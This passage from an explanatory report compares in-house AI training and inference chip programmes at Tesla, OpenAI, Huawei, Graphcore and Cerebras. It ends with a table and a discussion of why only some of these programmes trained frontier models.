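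Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said publicly that Tesla shut down Dojo because it was also designing a chip for its cars and robots, and he didn't think it made sense to develop two quite different designs. He called the next Dojo "an evolutionary dead end" (BusinessGhana, *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*) and expected the car chips to be "excellent for inference and at least pretty good for training". On 18 January 2026 he announced that Tesla would restart work on a third Dojo now that the design of its AI5 car chip was in good shape (TechNews, 2026). Musk has since said that this version is for computing in space, so Tesla has not revived its plan to train its driving models on Dojo.

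Like Google, Tesla had a guaranteed workload and a design team that started from scratch, but it lacked volume. Its driving models could justify a few thousand training chips, or perhaps tens of thousands, a small number over which to spread the cost of developing a chip, a network and a compiler. Tesla's car chips, by contrast, go into every vehicle it sells.

### OpenAI's chip with Broadcom

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is not designed for training. OpenAI (2026) unveiled it in June 2026 and planned the first deployments by the end of the year. OpenAI says its team went from first design to a design ready for manufacturing in nine months, with help from its models, and that test chips are already running one of its coding models. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design.

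The Information had reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted more power sooner than Broadcom could supply, and that the launch had slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third at the earliest, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI might be building its own chip*. Both accounts may be right, because the nine months cover only the path from design to factory, before manufacturing and testing.

Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes more details of Jalapeño that OpenAI presented in August. The chip runs at 13.4 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, slightly faster than TPU 8t, but at only 3.4 in 8-bit arithmetic, slower than Ironwood. Most chips lose half their speed when the number of bits doubles, but Jalapeño loses three-quarters, which shows how firmly OpenAI designed it to run existing models. Tom's Hardware doubts that the 4-bit format is precise enough for training. Broadcom Ethernet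 switches connect 128 chips at 600 GB/s each and 2,048 at 200 GB/s.

OpenAI is as well placed as any company to follow part of Google's approach, since it has frontier models, one of the largest inference workloads in the world and a hardware chief who used to lead TPU engineering. Its choice to begin with inference suggests that, even with these advantages, it sees an easier gain there than in training. The partnership is planning several generations of chips, and a later one could still take on training.

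### Huawei's Ascend

The companies above could buy a better chip from Nvidia instead of using their own. Huawei mostly lost that option. It launched the Ascend 910 for training in August 2019, three months after the United States put the company on a trade blacklist. Further rules in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its newer chips come mainly from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer several years behind TSMC. Separate American rules restrict which Nvidia chips Chinese companies can buy.

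Huawei couldn't make a chip as fast as Nvidia's, so it connected more chips together. Its CloudMatrix384 system, which appeared in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips through optical fibre and the switches described earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated that year that the system reaches about 300 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, against 180 for Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 rack. Huawei therefore needs more than five times as many chips to get 1.7 times the speed, and its system uses nearly four times the power. Buyers in China can accept that trade-off more easily than buyers in places where electricity is scarce.

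In September 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950, with 8,192 newer chips. It is planned for the end of 2026, and Huawei expects it to reach 8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. An Ironwood pod has about 12% more chips and is five times as fast. The Atlas 950 is the only design covered here, apart from Google's own, that puts more than 8,000 accelerators on one fast network, and Huawei is connecting so many because each chip is slow.

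Huawei wrote its own compiler and kernel software, CANN, and its own framework, MindSpore, and also supports PyTorch. It runs its Pangu language models on this software. In May 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They used simulations to choose a model shape that suited the chips, as Google does for TPUs. The run reached 30% of the chips' peak speed, and the team reported results comparable with those of DeepSeek's R1 model, released four months earlier. Google's PaLM sustained 57.8% on TPU v4, but it wasn't a mixture-of-experts model, and those are harder to run efficiently.

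DeepSeek, an outside customer, had a worse experience with Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them, with Huawei's engineers on site, and had failed to complete a run. It went back to Nvidia GPUs for training and used Ascend for inference. People familiar with the attempt mentioned instability, slow connections between chips and weak software. Huawei's own team had presumably learned to work around those problems, but DeepSeek, though a skilled developer, had not.

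### Start-ups without a workload

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, sold a training accelerator but had no large models of its own. Its 2020 chip had 1,472 small cores and about 900 MB of very fast on-chip memory, with no HBM. That suited the models of the late 2010s. Training a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, takes about 1.75 TB at ten bytes per weight, which would fill the on-chip memory of nearly 2,000 Graphcore processors. Developers could keep data in ordinary memory outside the chip, but it was much slower.

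Graphcore had its own compiler, Poplar, and an early partnership with Microsoft, which offered the chips in its cloud, but few other companies followed. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of about $205 million. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, less than earlier investors had put in. A company with its own large models would have noticed the shift to bigger ones early, but Graphcore had to learn about it from its few customers.

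Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, and the 2024 version has 44 GB of on-chip memory. Unlike Graphcore, it found a committed buyer in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that provided 83% of its revenue in 2023. The two companies built supercomputers together and trained Jais, an Arabic and English language model whose first version had 13 billion weights. G42's orders kept Cerebras going, but G42 wasn't training a frontier model that Cerebras could learn from. In January 2026, Cerebras signed an inference deal with OpenAI worth more than $10 billion.

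### The four factors side by side

| Company and chip | Chips on the fast network | Compiler and kernels | Assured workload | Frontier model trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, TPU | 9,216 (Ironwood) | XLA, Google's own | Gemini, search, advertising | Yes |
| Amazon, Trainium | 64, then 144; 1,152 planned | Builds on XLA; Anthropic writes its own kernels | Anthropic, some Amazon services | Partly: Claude, in unknown share |
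| Meta, MTIA | 16, then 72 | PyTorch and Triton | Recommendation, then inference | No, only recommendation models |
| Microsoft, Maia | 4 linked directly; up to 6,144 over Ethernet | PyTorch and Triton | Copilot, OpenAI's models | No |
| Tesla, Dojo | 25 to a tile; 3,000 planned | Tesla's own | Driving models | No, and it wasn't the aim |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 128 at full speed; 2,048 in all | OpenAI's own kernels | ChatGPT and coding tools | No, inference only |
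| Huawei, Ascend | 384; 8,192 planned | CANN, Huawei's own | Pangu, Chinese customers | Close to it: Pangu Ultra MoE |
| Graphcore | Up to a few hundred | Poplar, its own | None | No |
| Cerebras | One wafer, joined to others over a slower network | Its own | G42 | No |

A large internal workload hasn't been enough for a company to succeed with its own training chip. Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and OpenAI all had one, but none has trained a frontier language model on its own chip. Success also hasn't required a giant pod, since Anthropic has trained on Trainium2 in groups of 64 chips.

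Google, Amazon and Huawei each had a developer that put large training runs on the chip while it was still immature. The developer was in-house at Google and Huawei and a customer at Amazon. Researchers at Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could get Nvidia GPUs and used them. This pattern is partly circular, because no model gets trained on a chip unless somebody decides to use it. The reasons for that decision are more useful to know. Amazon offered investment and cheap memory bandwidth, while export limits had removed much of Huawei's competition.

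The age of each programme is another explanation that fits the same nine rows. Google had its first training chip in 2017, Huawei in 2019 and Amazon in 2020, while Meta and Microsoft announced their first accelerators in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026. The newer programmes may need more time. Graphcore is the exception, as it began selling chips before Amazon did but had no large workload, so the table is at least consistent with a programme needing both time and a large workload.

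Another explanation is that companies turned to inference because it was worth more. Demand for it grew very quickly, it needs fewer chips to work together, and one broken chip interrupts some users instead of an entire training run. Song's comment about Meta fits this explanation, and so does OpenAI's choice of first chip. Microsoft's cancelled training chip and Meta's long struggle suggest that the difficulty of building training chips mattered too, but the public record isn't enough to separate the two motives.

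Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, and several of the reported causes aren't in the table, including staff turnover at Microsoft, reorganisation at Meta and small volume at Tesla. Still, Amazon's case shows that a company can have a frontier developer train on its chips without owning a frontier model, and Meta's shows that owning both the chips and the models isn't enough.
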